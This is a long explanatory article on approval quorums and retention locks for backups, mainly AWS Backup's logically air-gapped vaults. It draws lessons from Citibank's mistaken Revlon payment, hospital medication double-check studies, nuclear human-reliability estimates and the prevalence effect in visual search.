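| Deletion | Snapshots, backups and data sources | Servers, backup jobs, storage policies and more | Images, except some deletions that start from a database |
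| Shorter retention | Changes to SLA domains | By default, only on copies associated with Air Gap Protect | Changes to an image's expiry, and to backup policies if selected; not changes to retention levels |
| Approvals besides the requester | 1 by default; the customer can raise it | 1 by default; the customer can raise it | 1 |
| Exemptions | Service accounts named in a policy | Users and groups on exclusion lists; new customers of service providers for 7 days | Individual users, with optional limits on operation and time since version 11.0 |
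| Can software approve? | Yes, through a service account | Commvault doesn't say | Cohesity doesn't say |
| Requests expire after | A limit the customer sets; 24 hours in Rubrik's example | 10 days by default | 72 hours by default; 24 to 168 allowed |

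## AWS Backup: approval to restore, a lock against deletion

In AWS, Amazon's cloud, a logically air-gapped vault has a lock that stops everyone from deleting a recovery point before its retention ends. Approvers instead decide who may restore the data. Their approval matters most when the company has lost control of the account that owns the vault. In the approval features of Azure, Veeam, IBM, Rubrik, Commvault and NetBackup, by contrast, a second person can allow someone to delete backups early.

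An air gap is ordinarily a physical break between a computer and any network, but AWS Backup's "logically air-gapped" vaults use permissions and encryption to separate backups. AWS (2025) added approval teams to these vaults on 17 June 2025. The vaults could then hold only copies of backups stored elsewhere, but in November AWS (2025) began letting customers send backups straight to them. Customers who do this avoid paying for a second copy, but the locked vault may then hold their only backups, so losing access to it would be more serious.

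### What the lock forbids

AWS's vault lock has two modes. In governance mode, anyone with the right permission can remove the lock, so it won't stop an intruder who has the login of an administrator with that permission. In compliance mode, once any grace period has ended, nobody can remove the lock, not even AWS or the root user (the login with full power over an account). AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* says vaults of this type always use compliance mode.

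The lock prevents users from shortening retention as well as deleting backups. AWS doesn't let any user delete a recovery point in a locked vault or change its lifecycle settings. Those settings include the recovery point's expiry date, according to AWS's *UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle*. An attempt to cut the retention of 30 existing daily backups from 30 days to 3 would therefore fail, and each would last its full 30 days. The rule covers any lifecycle change, so it presumably blocks longer retention too.

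Future backups have less protection. Each air-gapped vault has a minimum and a maximum retention, and a backup or copy job with a retention outside that range fails. The minimum can be as low as seven days, which would let an intruder cut a backup plan's retention from 35 days to seven and wait for the older recovery points to expire, as with NetBackup's retention levels. A 35-day minimum would prevent this, although the intruder could still stop backups altogether.

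The company has to get these limits right at the start. An ordinary vault has a grace period of at least three days before a compliance lock becomes permanent. An air-gapped vault appears to have none, since the lock date in AWS's sample record matches the creation date. An administrator can still delete an empty vault, so the company should check the limits before the first backup arrives.

Closing the AWS account eventually deletes its backups, even those in a locked vault. AWS suspends the account for 90 days with its backups intact, then deletes the vault's contents. An intruder with enough control could presumably close the account, but the company would have those 90 days to notice and reopen it.

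The lock also doesn't stop someone from disabling the machine image that a server backup depends on, which blocks the restore until an administrator enables the image again.

### Getting back in from a clean account

An intruder with root access can't delete the locked backups but can shut the company out of the account. The data is then safe, but the company can't use it until it gets back in. AWS explains that regaining access used to require going through its support staff. An approval team gives the company another way to reach the backups. The procedure is roughly as follows.

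1. An administrator creates a team of at least three approvers and sets the quorum, which AWS calls the approval threshold, to two or more. The team becomes active once everyone invited has accepted.
2. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault and with a recovery account, a separate account that the company keeps for emergencies.
3. An administrator of the vault's account attaches the team to the vault.
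4. After an attack, someone in the recovery account requests access, giving the vault's full identifier and, optionally, a comment.
5. The approvers receive an email, sign in to a separate approval portal and vote. They have 24 hours, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. Once enough of them agree, AWS creates a "restore access" vault in the recovery account. It holds no data but gives a read-only view of the locked vault, from which staff can restore recovery points.

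The company has to complete the first three steps before an attack. AWS warns that during an incident, an administrator can share the team with a recovery account only if the account that owns the team is still accessible. It also advises keeping the vault's identifier offline.

AWS says an attacker with root access to the vault's account can't prevent this kind of recovery. That is less certain if the attacker also controls the management account, which runs the company's group of accounts and may contain the team. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* therefore recommends keeping the team in a second group of accounts, much as Microsoft recommends putting a Resource Guard in another tenant. AWS also suggests using a different supplier for the approvers' login system, so that one failure doesn't affect both groups.

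### What can go wrong with a vote

According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers see details including the requester's identity and account, the operation, the time and any comments. They approve access to the whole vault, so an approver who thinks the company needs only the payroll server can't limit the approval to that server's recovery points.

If an approver agrees to a harmful request, the requester can steal the data by restoring it into another account and reading it. The company wouldn't lose the backups, because no one can change or delete the originals through the restore access vault. Requests can come only from accounts with which the company has shared the team, so a thief would first have to take over one of those accounts.

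A thief who managed that could damage the company's main systems and then, posing as a member of the recovery team, ask for access because those systems are down. The emergency would be real, so the request would convince an approver who checked only whether there had been an attack. AWS advises approvers to confirm requests through a separate channel. They should call the person who is supposed to be running the recovery.

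An unanswered request also does more harm here than in products that require approval for deletion. There, the backups simply stay, whereas here the company remains locked out and has to ask again. With the earlier illustrative figures for independent approvers, a 2 of 3 quorum approves 89.6% of genuine requests and 2.8% of harmful ones, while a 2 of 5 quorum approves 99.3% and 8.1%. A company that fears being unable to restore more than it fears data theft might reasonably prefer 2 of 5.

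Approvers also change jobs and stop reading their email. In March 2026 AWS added test votes to find approvers who don't respond. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running a test vote every 90 days.

### Protecting the approval team

AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* calls an active team "self-protecting". An administrator needs the team's approval to change its members, lower its quorum or delete it. New approvers must also accept their invitations, according to AWS's *Update an approval team*.

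Detaching the team from the vault, or replacing it with another, also requires the current team's approval, which is separate from any approval to restore. This is stronger than Azure's arrangement, in which a role granted for one deletion also lets the requester disconnect the vault from its Resource Guard.

The team must also approve any request to withdraw access it has granted, so an intruder in the vault's account can't cut off a recovery in progress. But if the team has approved a thief by mistake, it must vote again to remove the thief's access, and the thief can keep restoring data in the meantime.

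Attaching the first approval team to a vault needs no approval, because the vault has no team yet. An intruder who gained access to the vault at that stage could presumably attach a team of accomplices, and the company would then need that team's approval to remove it. AWS suggests a policy across the company's accounts that allows administrators to attach only a named team.

### The one-time passcode

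Approvers sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's directory of users. Until 2026, an administrator of that directory could reset approvers' credentials and vote in their names, so one person could have cast all the votes needed for a quorum. Storm-0501 got past multi-factor login in a similar way.

AWS (2026) described this weakness in February when it introduced a six-digit code for voting. AWS emails the code to the approver's registered address, and the approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. On 27 May, AWS (2026) announced that AWS Backup now requires the code for votes on logically air-gapped vaults. Customers don't have to turn the check on.

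Resetting a password is no longer enough to cast someone else's vote. An administrator who can also read the approvers' email could presumably still cast their votes, so the company should have different people run the directory and the mail system. The code does not prevent a real approver from being deceived into approving a request.

### Has AWS added approval for deletion?

AWS has not extended multi-party approval to deleting recovery points or shortening retention. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists four protected operations for backups: creating a restore access vault, revoking that access, and attaching or detaching an approval team. The service's change log, which AWS last updated on 30 July 2026, doesn't record deletion or retention changes as additions. Since April, AWS has let customers of another service require approval before anyone imports a root certificate, which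 determines what other certificates a payment system trusts (AWS, 2026).

Requiring approval for deletion would add no protection to an air-gapped vault while its lock is in force. It would be useful in ordinary vaults, where a company must now rely on permissions, a governance lock, which a powerful administrator can remove, or a compliance lock, which nobody can remove.

### Choosing between approval and a lock

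A lock allows no exceptions, so nobody can get around it with a false reason, a stolen login or an AI agent's confident explanation. It also works when every approver is asleep. That is a strong argument for locking the backups that a company will need after an attack.

The lock also preserves mistakes. For example, someone might send a 10,000 GB backup to an air-gapped vault, intending to keep it for 35 days, but enter a longer period. AWS prices such a vault in Ireland at $0.0575 per GB per month. The figures in the table are based on a constant price, payment for all 10,000 GB, and 30-day months.

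| Retention entered | Total storage cost | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days, as intended | $671 | None |
| 90 days | $1,725 | $1,054 |
| 7 years (2,557 days) | $49,009 | $48,338 |

If deletion required approval instead of being locked, a colleague could confirm the error and the company could delete the backup at once, saving nearly all of that $48,338. But approvers sometimes agree to harmful deletions. Suppose the seven-year mistake has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, so the lock's expected cost is $4,834. Suppose also that a harmful deletion request has a 5% chance of arriving that year, and that a 2 of 3 quorum approves it 7.7% of the time, the earlier figure that included shared error. The expected cost of relying on approval is then 0.385% of what the company would lose if its backups were deleted. The lock is cheaper if that loss would exceed about $1.26 million.

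All these inputs are invented, but the company largely controls one of them, the cost of a mistake. If the vault's maximum retention is 90 days, the seven-year job fails and the worst possible mistake costs $1,054. The lock then becomes cheaper once the potential loss exceeds about $27,000. A company that needs both 35-day and seven-year backups should therefore put them in separate vaults, because a vault that accepts both won't block the mistake. Someone also has to watch for failed jobs, since they leave no backup.

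The maximum retention period is optional in an ordinary vault, where a mistake can be worse. AWS warns that a recovery point with its retention set to "Always" stays forever once the compliance lock is permanent. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, the only way to remove such a lock is to terminate the account, which deletes all its other backups too. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* recommends company-wide policies to restrict the periods that administrators can choose before they create a lock.

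The need to erase data is a stronger argument for approval than storage bills are. A backup may contain customer records that the company has promised to erase, or medical files that someone copied to the wrong server. AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration* notes that a maximum retention can help when a company's policies require it to destroy data after a certain time. But if a backup has six years of retention left, that doesn't help a customer who asks for erasure next week. Two approvers could examine the request and allow the deletion, and if soft delete were on, the company could still reverse their decision for a while. Even Rubrik's retention lock allows a slow exception, through two company officials and Rubrik's support staff.

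A short lock avoids much of this conflict. If a company locks its backups for 35 days, no intruder can delete the last month of recovery points, and any data the company should have erased disappears from them within 35 days. The company also needs some older backups in case it doesn't notice corruption within that time.

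## Citibank's three approvers and the mistaken 2020 payment

An approval rule, unlike a lock, works only if people notice that a request is wrong. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, but it also sent $894 million of principal, which Revlon didn't have to repay until 2023. Three people handled the payment, and none of them noticed the mistake.

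Some lenders refused to return the money and the dispute went to trial, which produced an unusually detailed record of what each person saw. Judge Jesse Furman set out the facts in a February 2021 opinion, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) repeats them almost word for word.

### Why an interest payment involved the whole loan

Citibank administered the loan, collecting money from Revlon and passing it to the lenders. On 11 August, a few lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one, and Revlon had to pay them the interest that had built up to that day. Revlon decided to pay the other lenders their interest too, for administrative convenience.

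Citibank handled such payments in a program called Flexcube. The easiest way to make this payment, and perhaps the only way, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff then had to redirect the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank. Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless someone overrode the default, because most of the payments Citibank made with it went to third parties.

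So the staff had to enter a repayment that nobody wanted and rely on a setting to cancel most of it.

### Three fields, one of them set

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure requires three people for each transaction. A "maker" enters the payment, a "checker" reviews it, and an "approver" gives final consent. In backup products' terms, the maker is the requester and the other two are approvers, with a quorum of 2 of 2. For the 2020 payment, the maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the final approver was Vincent Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware.

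Flexcube's override menu included three fields named FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Under Citibank's manual, staff had to set all three to the wash account to keep principal in the bank. The maker, the checker and Fratta all believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough, so the maker set only that one.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the screen clearly showed PRINCIPAL directed to an internal account. The transaction looked right to anyone who read that label in its ordinary sense and hadn't read the manual.

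At 5:45 p.m. the maker emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the transaction and sent Fratta a similar note. Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker took the final steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and prompted him to confirm. The warning didn't show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". Shortly after 6:00 he told the team that the payment had gone through as planned.

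### Why the evidence looked normal

Almost everything the three people saw was consistent with a correct payment. The table compares what they saw with what they would probably have seen if the principal had stayed in the bank.

| What staff saw | When | If the principal had stayed in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL set to the wash account | Before approval | The same, with two more fields set |
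| Emails saying that the principal was going to the wash account | Before approval | The same |
| A warning that funds would leave the bank | Before release | Presumably the same, because the interest had to leave |
| Screenshots listing $7.8 million and $894 million as paid | After release | Perhaps the same two amounts |
| A list of mismatched credits and debits | Next morning | No $894 million discrepancy |

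Before the release, only the two unset fields could have revealed the mistake, and only to someone who knew what they did.

The screenshots show that displaying a large number isn't always enough to expose a mistake. The maker saw $894 million under "Amount Paid" and wasn't alarmed, because he expected that sum to move to the wash account. A useful display would have shown the total leaving the bank, which should have been $7.8 million but was actually about $902 million. Anyone could have seen that difference without understanding FRONT and FUND.

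Citibank already had the correct figure in two other places. Revlon had sent it only enough money for the interest, and the notices that Citibank sent to lenders at about 5:30 listed only interest. A program that compared the outgoing wires with either figure could have stopped the payment.

### Shared misunderstanding and rubber-stamping

The Citibank staff checked the transaction rather than rubber-stamping it, but they relied on a false belief about how the software worked.

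Fratta may have relied heavily on the checker's note, because his reply repeated what the checker had just told him, and both reviews and the release took little more than a quarter of an hour. But his behaviour the next day suggests that a closer look at the screen wouldn't have changed his mind. By then he knew that the principal had left the bank, yet he sent screenshots to the technical support team and said the boxes were "checked appropriately". He also warned his own team that the wash account setting did not work.

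Fratta looked at the wrong settings and thought they were right, though he had good reason to suspect them. Later that day he learned that the software had done what the manual described. In testimony reported by Banking Dive, he accepted that he was "one of the humans responsible for the error."

The two failures need different remedies. An approver who approves requests without checking them might do better with fewer requests or a rule that they must open each one. With these measures, Citibank's staff would probably still have approved the payment, but more slowly. They needed different information, such as the manual's instruction or the amount leaving the bank.

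Phoning the requester is good protection against a stolen login, but it wouldn't have helped either, because the maker would have honestly confirmed that he was sending only interest. The approvers were right to believe that this was his intention, but they mistakenly thought the settings would do it.

Adding approvers who held the same belief wouldn't have helped, as in the earlier arithmetic on shared error. According to Banking Dive, Fratta oversaw six Citibank employees and nine from Wipro. The case doesn't show how many of them shared the belief, but a fourth approver who had learned the task from the other three would probably have agreed with them.

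A fourth person who knew the manual might well have refused to approve the payment. The military's two-person rule would have required someone with that knowledge. Citibank's procedure used three people, more than that rule requires, but none of them could detect the wrong step.

One payment isn't enough to tell how often approvers share a misunderstanding. This case reached court because all three approvers were wrong, while payments that a checker stopped in time left no court record.

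### The checker finds the mistake

At about 9:00 the next morning, the checker began his routine review of "cash breaks", mismatches between the previous day's credits and debits. He noticed surprisingly large ones and realised that the principal had gone to the lenders. At 9:37 he emailed Fratta that the money seemed to have gone out.

The same man had approved the payment about 15 hours earlier. He still believed the settings were correct and asked whether to report a technical problem. But he could now see where the money had gone, so he recognised the mistake without understanding its cause.

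This is probably the most useful detail in the case for anyone designing an approval screen. Training every approver in every setting is difficult, and the training goes out of date when the software changes. If the system calculates the result of a change and shows it to approvers, they can notice a mistake even if they misunderstand the settings.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a *Financial Times* article reprinted in *The Irish Times*, describes how it happened.

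A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee needed to delete the zeros but didn't. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, missed the error too, and the bank processed the payment the next business day.

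A third employee caught the mistaken credit 90 minutes after it was posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The balances showed the effect of the payment, whereas the first two employees had been dealing with the transaction itself. Citi reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee caught the error because of what they were looking at, much like the checker in the Revlon case. It is less clear why the second employee missed it. $81 trillion has 14 digits before the decimal point, and anyone who read it properly should have known it was wrong. The second employee may have approved it without looking, or the unfamiliar screen may have made the amount hard to read. Either seems more likely than that the first two employees both believed the figure was correct.

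In another error that month, an employee in Citi's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the dollar-amount field and almost moved about $6 billion (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). The bank noticed on the next business day. It has since introduced a company-wide tool to help vet unusually large payments and has fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion error.

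The Irish Times reports that Citi had 13 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2023 and 10 in 2024. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. The figures don't include the bad payments that approvers stopped, so they can't be used to calculate how often second checks fail. Regulators ordered Citi to fix its controls in 2020, and the bank hopes an audit it plans to submit by early 2027 will persuade them to lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

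Just as a payment tool can look for unusual amounts, backup software could flag any request that removes far more recovery points than normal. This would catch a company-wide cut in retention, but it might miss the deletion of one payroll server's backups, which could be no larger than a routine clean-up.

### The same mistake with a retention setting

A backup administrator could easily repeat the Revlon mistake. Suppose a company keeps 30 daily recovery points and wants to keep future ones for only 7 days. The administrator changes the policy from 30 days to 7 and writes "new backups only" in the request. Two approvers see the 7 in the policy and agree. If the product also applies the new limit to existing recovery points, as Azure does, the next clean-up removes 23 of them.

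All three people could reasonably believe this. In Veeam, shortening the immutability period leaves existing restore points protected for the original period. An administrator who learned that rule might assume retention works the same way in another product. The approvers would have read the request and the setting carefully and thought the two matched.

The approval screen could prevent this by stating that the change will delete 23 existing recovery points and leave none older than 7 days. A message that the change "affects 30 recovery points" would be much less useful, because approvers might expect that number even from a harmless change. Flexcube's warning had this problem. It was accurate, but it would have been the same for the intended payment as for the mistaken one.

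Nobody at Citibank was trying to deceive anyone, but a dishonest requester who knows what colleagues misunderstand can exploit the misunderstanding. This is safer for the requester than inventing a story about a scrapped server, because the approvers can check the stated reason and find nothing false in it. If someone discovers the damage later, the requester can plausibly claim to have made the same mistake as everyone else.

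### Getting the money back

A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, unlike a deleted backup. Managers representing about 200 of Revlon's lenders returned roughly $385 million when Citibank asked. Ten other managers refused to return about $500 million, and Judge Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. In September 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned that ruling, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment. The last of them agreed that December to return the money, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

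Checking the following day is a good safeguard for payments because someone else still has the money and a court can order its return. For backups, a next-day check helps only if soft delete or another copy has preserved the recovery point, since nobody can return the only copy once it is permanently deleted.

Backup teams would also have to create a list like the one the checker used. Banks routinely compare debits with credits, so a missing $894 million shows up as a mismatch. A backup system may treat a recovery point that expired under the current policy as normal, even if someone changed that policy by mistake the day before. To notice the loss, the company needs a separate record of how many recovery points each server should have, and the person changing the policy must not be able to edit it. A program could compare that record with the vault every morning to find losses while soft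 delete still allows a restore.

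## Double-checking of medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have better data on how often second checks work than a single case like Citibank's can provide. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them, and researchers have observed these checks and counted errors. The results are mostly disappointing, and one likely reason is that the second nurse usually hears the answer before checking it.

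*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) dates double-checking to the 1960s, when US hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, campaigns against mandatory double-checking. She also helped to produce much of the best evidence on it, so the numbers are worth looking at as well as her conclusions.

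### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer alone and then compares it with what the first nurse prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second some or all of the answer beforehand.

Suppose a doctor orders a drug at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kg. The drug contains 100 mg per millilitre, so the right dose is 300 mg, or 3 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 30 kg and draws up 4.5 ml. If that nurse says "450 mg, so 4.5 ml", a colleague may confirm that 4.5 ml contains 450 mg and approve the dose. A colleague who starts from the doctor's order and the child's chart gets 3 ml and sees that the two doses differ.

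The primed version risks confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. Citibank's checker primed the final approver with a note that the principal was going to the wash account.

### Watching 5,140 doses

In 2016, Westbrook and her colleagues studied double-checking at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

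The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Its policy included a flow chart and an instruction that nurses not give each other details of the medicine. Nurses nearly always involved a colleague but made an independent check for only 36 doses (1.0%). They made a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%.

The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, they found that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They found no clear effect on the potential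 severity of errors either.

This is good evidence against a large benefit from primed checks, but it can't rule out a modest one because only 231 doses lacked a complete check. The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 are too few to analyse.

Double checks seemed to work better when nurses could choose whether to do them. Nurses chose to check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which checking was optional. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and their adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nearly all these checks were primed too, so a primed check can still be useful. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure about something in particular. But because nurses picked which doses to check, those doses may have differed from the rest in ways that the researchers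 didn't measure.

### Where a second nurse did help

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviews the quantitative evidence published up to October 2018. It covers 13 studies, rates only three as good, and concludes that there is too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. Four of the studies had results that favoured double checks to some degree, but none measured harm to patients.

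| Setting | Size | Result with double checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric wards, Australia, 1992 | 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 | Some errors counted only if staff reported them |
| Insulin injections, US, 2016 | 5,238 injections | Odds of an error 15% lower, but not significantly | Only the double-check group reported its own errors |
| Adult hospital, Finland, 2015 | 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 56% lower | Not randomised |
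| Simulated patient, 2018 | 43 pairs of nurses | More planted errors caught | The two groups gave different drugs |

The geriatric wards had by far the most data. The difference there was about one error avoided for every 1,160 doses, which could matter a lot for a lethal drug but very little for a vitamin.

In a simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the double-checking pairs, 33% caught the wrong dose, against 9% of the single-check group. All the pairs caught the wrong drug, against 54% of the single-check group. According to Koyama and colleagues, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones did. The numbers are small, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, which the double-checking group gave, than with the sedative the single-check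 group gave.

Double-checking is harder in emergencies. In the practice sessions described in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step containing the error but missed it, and in the other 15 they presumably never checked that step. A requester who says a deletion is urgent may therefore get a weaker check as well as a faster one.

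The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a signature in a hospital record doesn't show which kind of check took place. The review also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip or shorten it. Similarly, a backup product's log records that someone approved a deletion, but not whether they looked at anything first.

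### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook and her colleagues have since tested properly independent checks in a randomised simulation, published in March 2026. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour sessions with two nurses in each. The nurses checked some sets of medicines alone and others independently in pairs, and had 640 opportunities in all to catch a planted error.

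| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent checks helped overall, but the whole benefit came from experienced nurses. The apparent decline among newer nurses was small enough to be chance.

The gain was also much smaller than it would be if nurses missed errors independently. If each nurse catches 66.3% of errors, two independent checkers would both miss 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% and together catch 88.6%. The actual pairs caught 77.7%. Some errors are probably hard for everyone, so two nurses are likely to miss the same ones. Nurses also made less effort when they knew a colleague would check too. Newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when acting as the first of two checkers. Psychologists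 call this reduced effort social loafing, and it is the same problem as the social shirking that Sagan feared among nuclear guards.

Westbrook writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to catch errors when working in pairs than when working alone. That figure appears to describe each nurse individually, because the two nurses together caught more errors than one nurse did. The pair's combined result matters more for a backup team, but the nurses' tendency to check less carefully in pairs is a good reason to tell requesters that they are still responsible for their own requests.

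### Should hospitals stop?

A double check in the Sydney wards took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers estimated that this used 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. Westbrook argues that patients would gain more if nurses spent the time watching for signs that a child was getting worse. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Researchers saw no rise in errors or deaths there among 4,417 children over 40 months.

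The best argument for double checks is that they might still prevent a rare catastrophe, which a study of ordinary errors could easily miss. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge this. British researchers are preparing a larger trial of withdrawing double checks, and their feasibility study received ethics approval in June 2026, according to the ISRCTN trial registry.

The argument for stopping double-checks is weaker for backups. The nurses in these studies were trying to give the right medicine and could ask for help if they were unsure. A dishonest administrator or a thief with a stolen login won't ask for a second opinion before deleting backups, so the requester can't be allowed to decide whether approval is needed. But making approval mandatory doesn't guarantee that the approver will catch mistakes.

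### Failure rates from nuclear plants

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to estimate how often people miss errors, even where nobody has measured it. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces their main method to a paper that Alan Swain gave in 1962. Swain and Henry Guttmann later wrote the standard reference, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they issued as a draft for comment in 1980 and in final form in 1983. The final edition gives these estimates of how often a checker fails to notice someone else's error.

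| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check, using written materials | 10% |
| Routine check, without written materials | 20% |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 5% |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Check by the other member of a two-person team, or by a second checker, on a routine task | 50% |

Swain and Guttmann estimated these rates from plants, simulators, industrial and military data, laboratory tasks and expert opinion, rather than measuring them for any particular job. They recommended using the handbook's figures to compare arrangements and to make rough comparisons between plants. They also gave wide margins, with the true value behind a 10% estimate plausibly anywhere from 2% to 50%.

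The ranking of the estimates is more useful than their exact values. A checker who has to measure something misses far fewer errors than one who looks over a colleague's work. Looking up how many recovery points a change will remove is the equivalent of measuring in a backup system.

The handbook also gives formulas for checks that are not independent. If a checker working alone misses an error with probability p, the chance of missing one that the first person has already missed is p with no dependence, (1 + 19p)/20 with low dependence, (1 + 6p)/7 with moderate, (1 + p)/2 with high, and 1 with complete dependence. For p = 10%, these come to 10%, 14.5%, 22.9%, 55% and 100%. So with high dependence, two people who would each miss 10% of errors alone miss 5.5% together, compared with 1% if they were independent.

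An analyst must judge which level of dependence applies, and nobody has measured it for backup approvers. Koyama and colleagues cite the handbook for the view that any priming can substantially reduce the chance of catching an error. An approver who has just read a persuasive reason from a trusted colleague could well be closer to high dependence than to low.

### People miss what they rarely see

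Even an unprimed checker may miss a bad request because almost every request is legitimate. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

Later work mostly supports it. In 2007 Wolfe's group found the same pattern with simulated X-rays of luggage, and several attempts to remove it failed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 30% of cancers when they read a set of mammograms as part of their normal work, where cancer is rare. They missed about 12% when half the images in a session showed cancer.

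The main objection is that some misses are slips of the hand. People who press "no" hundreds of times get fast at it, and may press it again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simple search task when people could correct their last answer, but Wolfe's group found in 2009 that it persisted in harder searches even when they could. An undo button may therefore help, but probably not enough when the harmful request is hard to spot.

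Applying the prevalence effect to backup approvals is an inference, since approvers read requests rather than search pictures. It seems reasonable, because Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect in 2018 when people had to pick out malicious emails. Harmful approval requests are also especially rare. If an approver handles 20 requests a week, or about 1,000 a year, and one of those is harmful, the rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest rate in Wolfe's 2005 experiment.

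A quorum is quite sensitive to each approver's error rate. Suppose three approvers decide independently and two must agree. If each wrongly approves 7% of harmful requests, 1.4% get through. If each wrongly approves 30%, 21.6% get through, so a roughly fourfold rise in each approver's error rate increases the quorum's about 15-fold. The 7% and 30% rates come from image searches, so they only illustrate how the errors multiply.

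### Looking up the backups before reading the reason

When a request to delete backups includes a reason, the approver's check is primed. Suppose an administrator asks to delete the backups of a file server and writes, "We replaced this server in March." The approver looks for evidence of the replacement, finds a ticket in the IT system and agrees. The ticket is real, but staff never moved the old contracts to the new server, and these backups hold the only copies.

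An independent version could work like this:

1. The approver receives the names of the affected backups and the exact change, without the requester's reason or summary.
2. The approver looks up the recovery points in the backup system, and looks up the server in a record that the requester can't edit.
3. The approver writes down how many recovery points the change will remove, what will be left, and whether another copy of the data exists.
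4. Only then does the approver open the reason and compare it with those notes.
5. If they don't fit, the approver refuses the request until the server's owner has explained the difference.

In the example, the approver would write at step 3 that no other copy of the contracts exists. "We replaced this server" would then look like a poor reason to delete them. Similarly, an approver who has already written "removes 27 of 30 recovery points" is less likely to accept "minor storage saving" as a description of a retention change.

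The company would probably have to arrange step 1 itself. Veeam's queue comes close, since it shows the backup's name and has no separate field for a reason.

A written instruction to check independently probably won't be enough, because the Sydney hospital had one and its nurses followed it 1% of the time. It would be better for the approval screen to hide the reason for the request until the approver enters the number of recovery points at risk. The approver then has to look at the backups, and the software can reject a wrong number, though this doesn't guarantee careful thought.

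Independent checks won't catch an error in the company's own records, just as two nurses can both correctly follow a wrong prescription. The trial with newer nurses is also a reason not to assign the checking to whoever is free.

At 6.4 minutes each, checking 20 requests a week would take a little over two hours. A company could keep the full procedure for production systems and for any change that removes many recovery points, and approve the deletion of disposable test backups more quickly. Software should sort the requests by their effects, because a dishonest requester would describe any request as routine.

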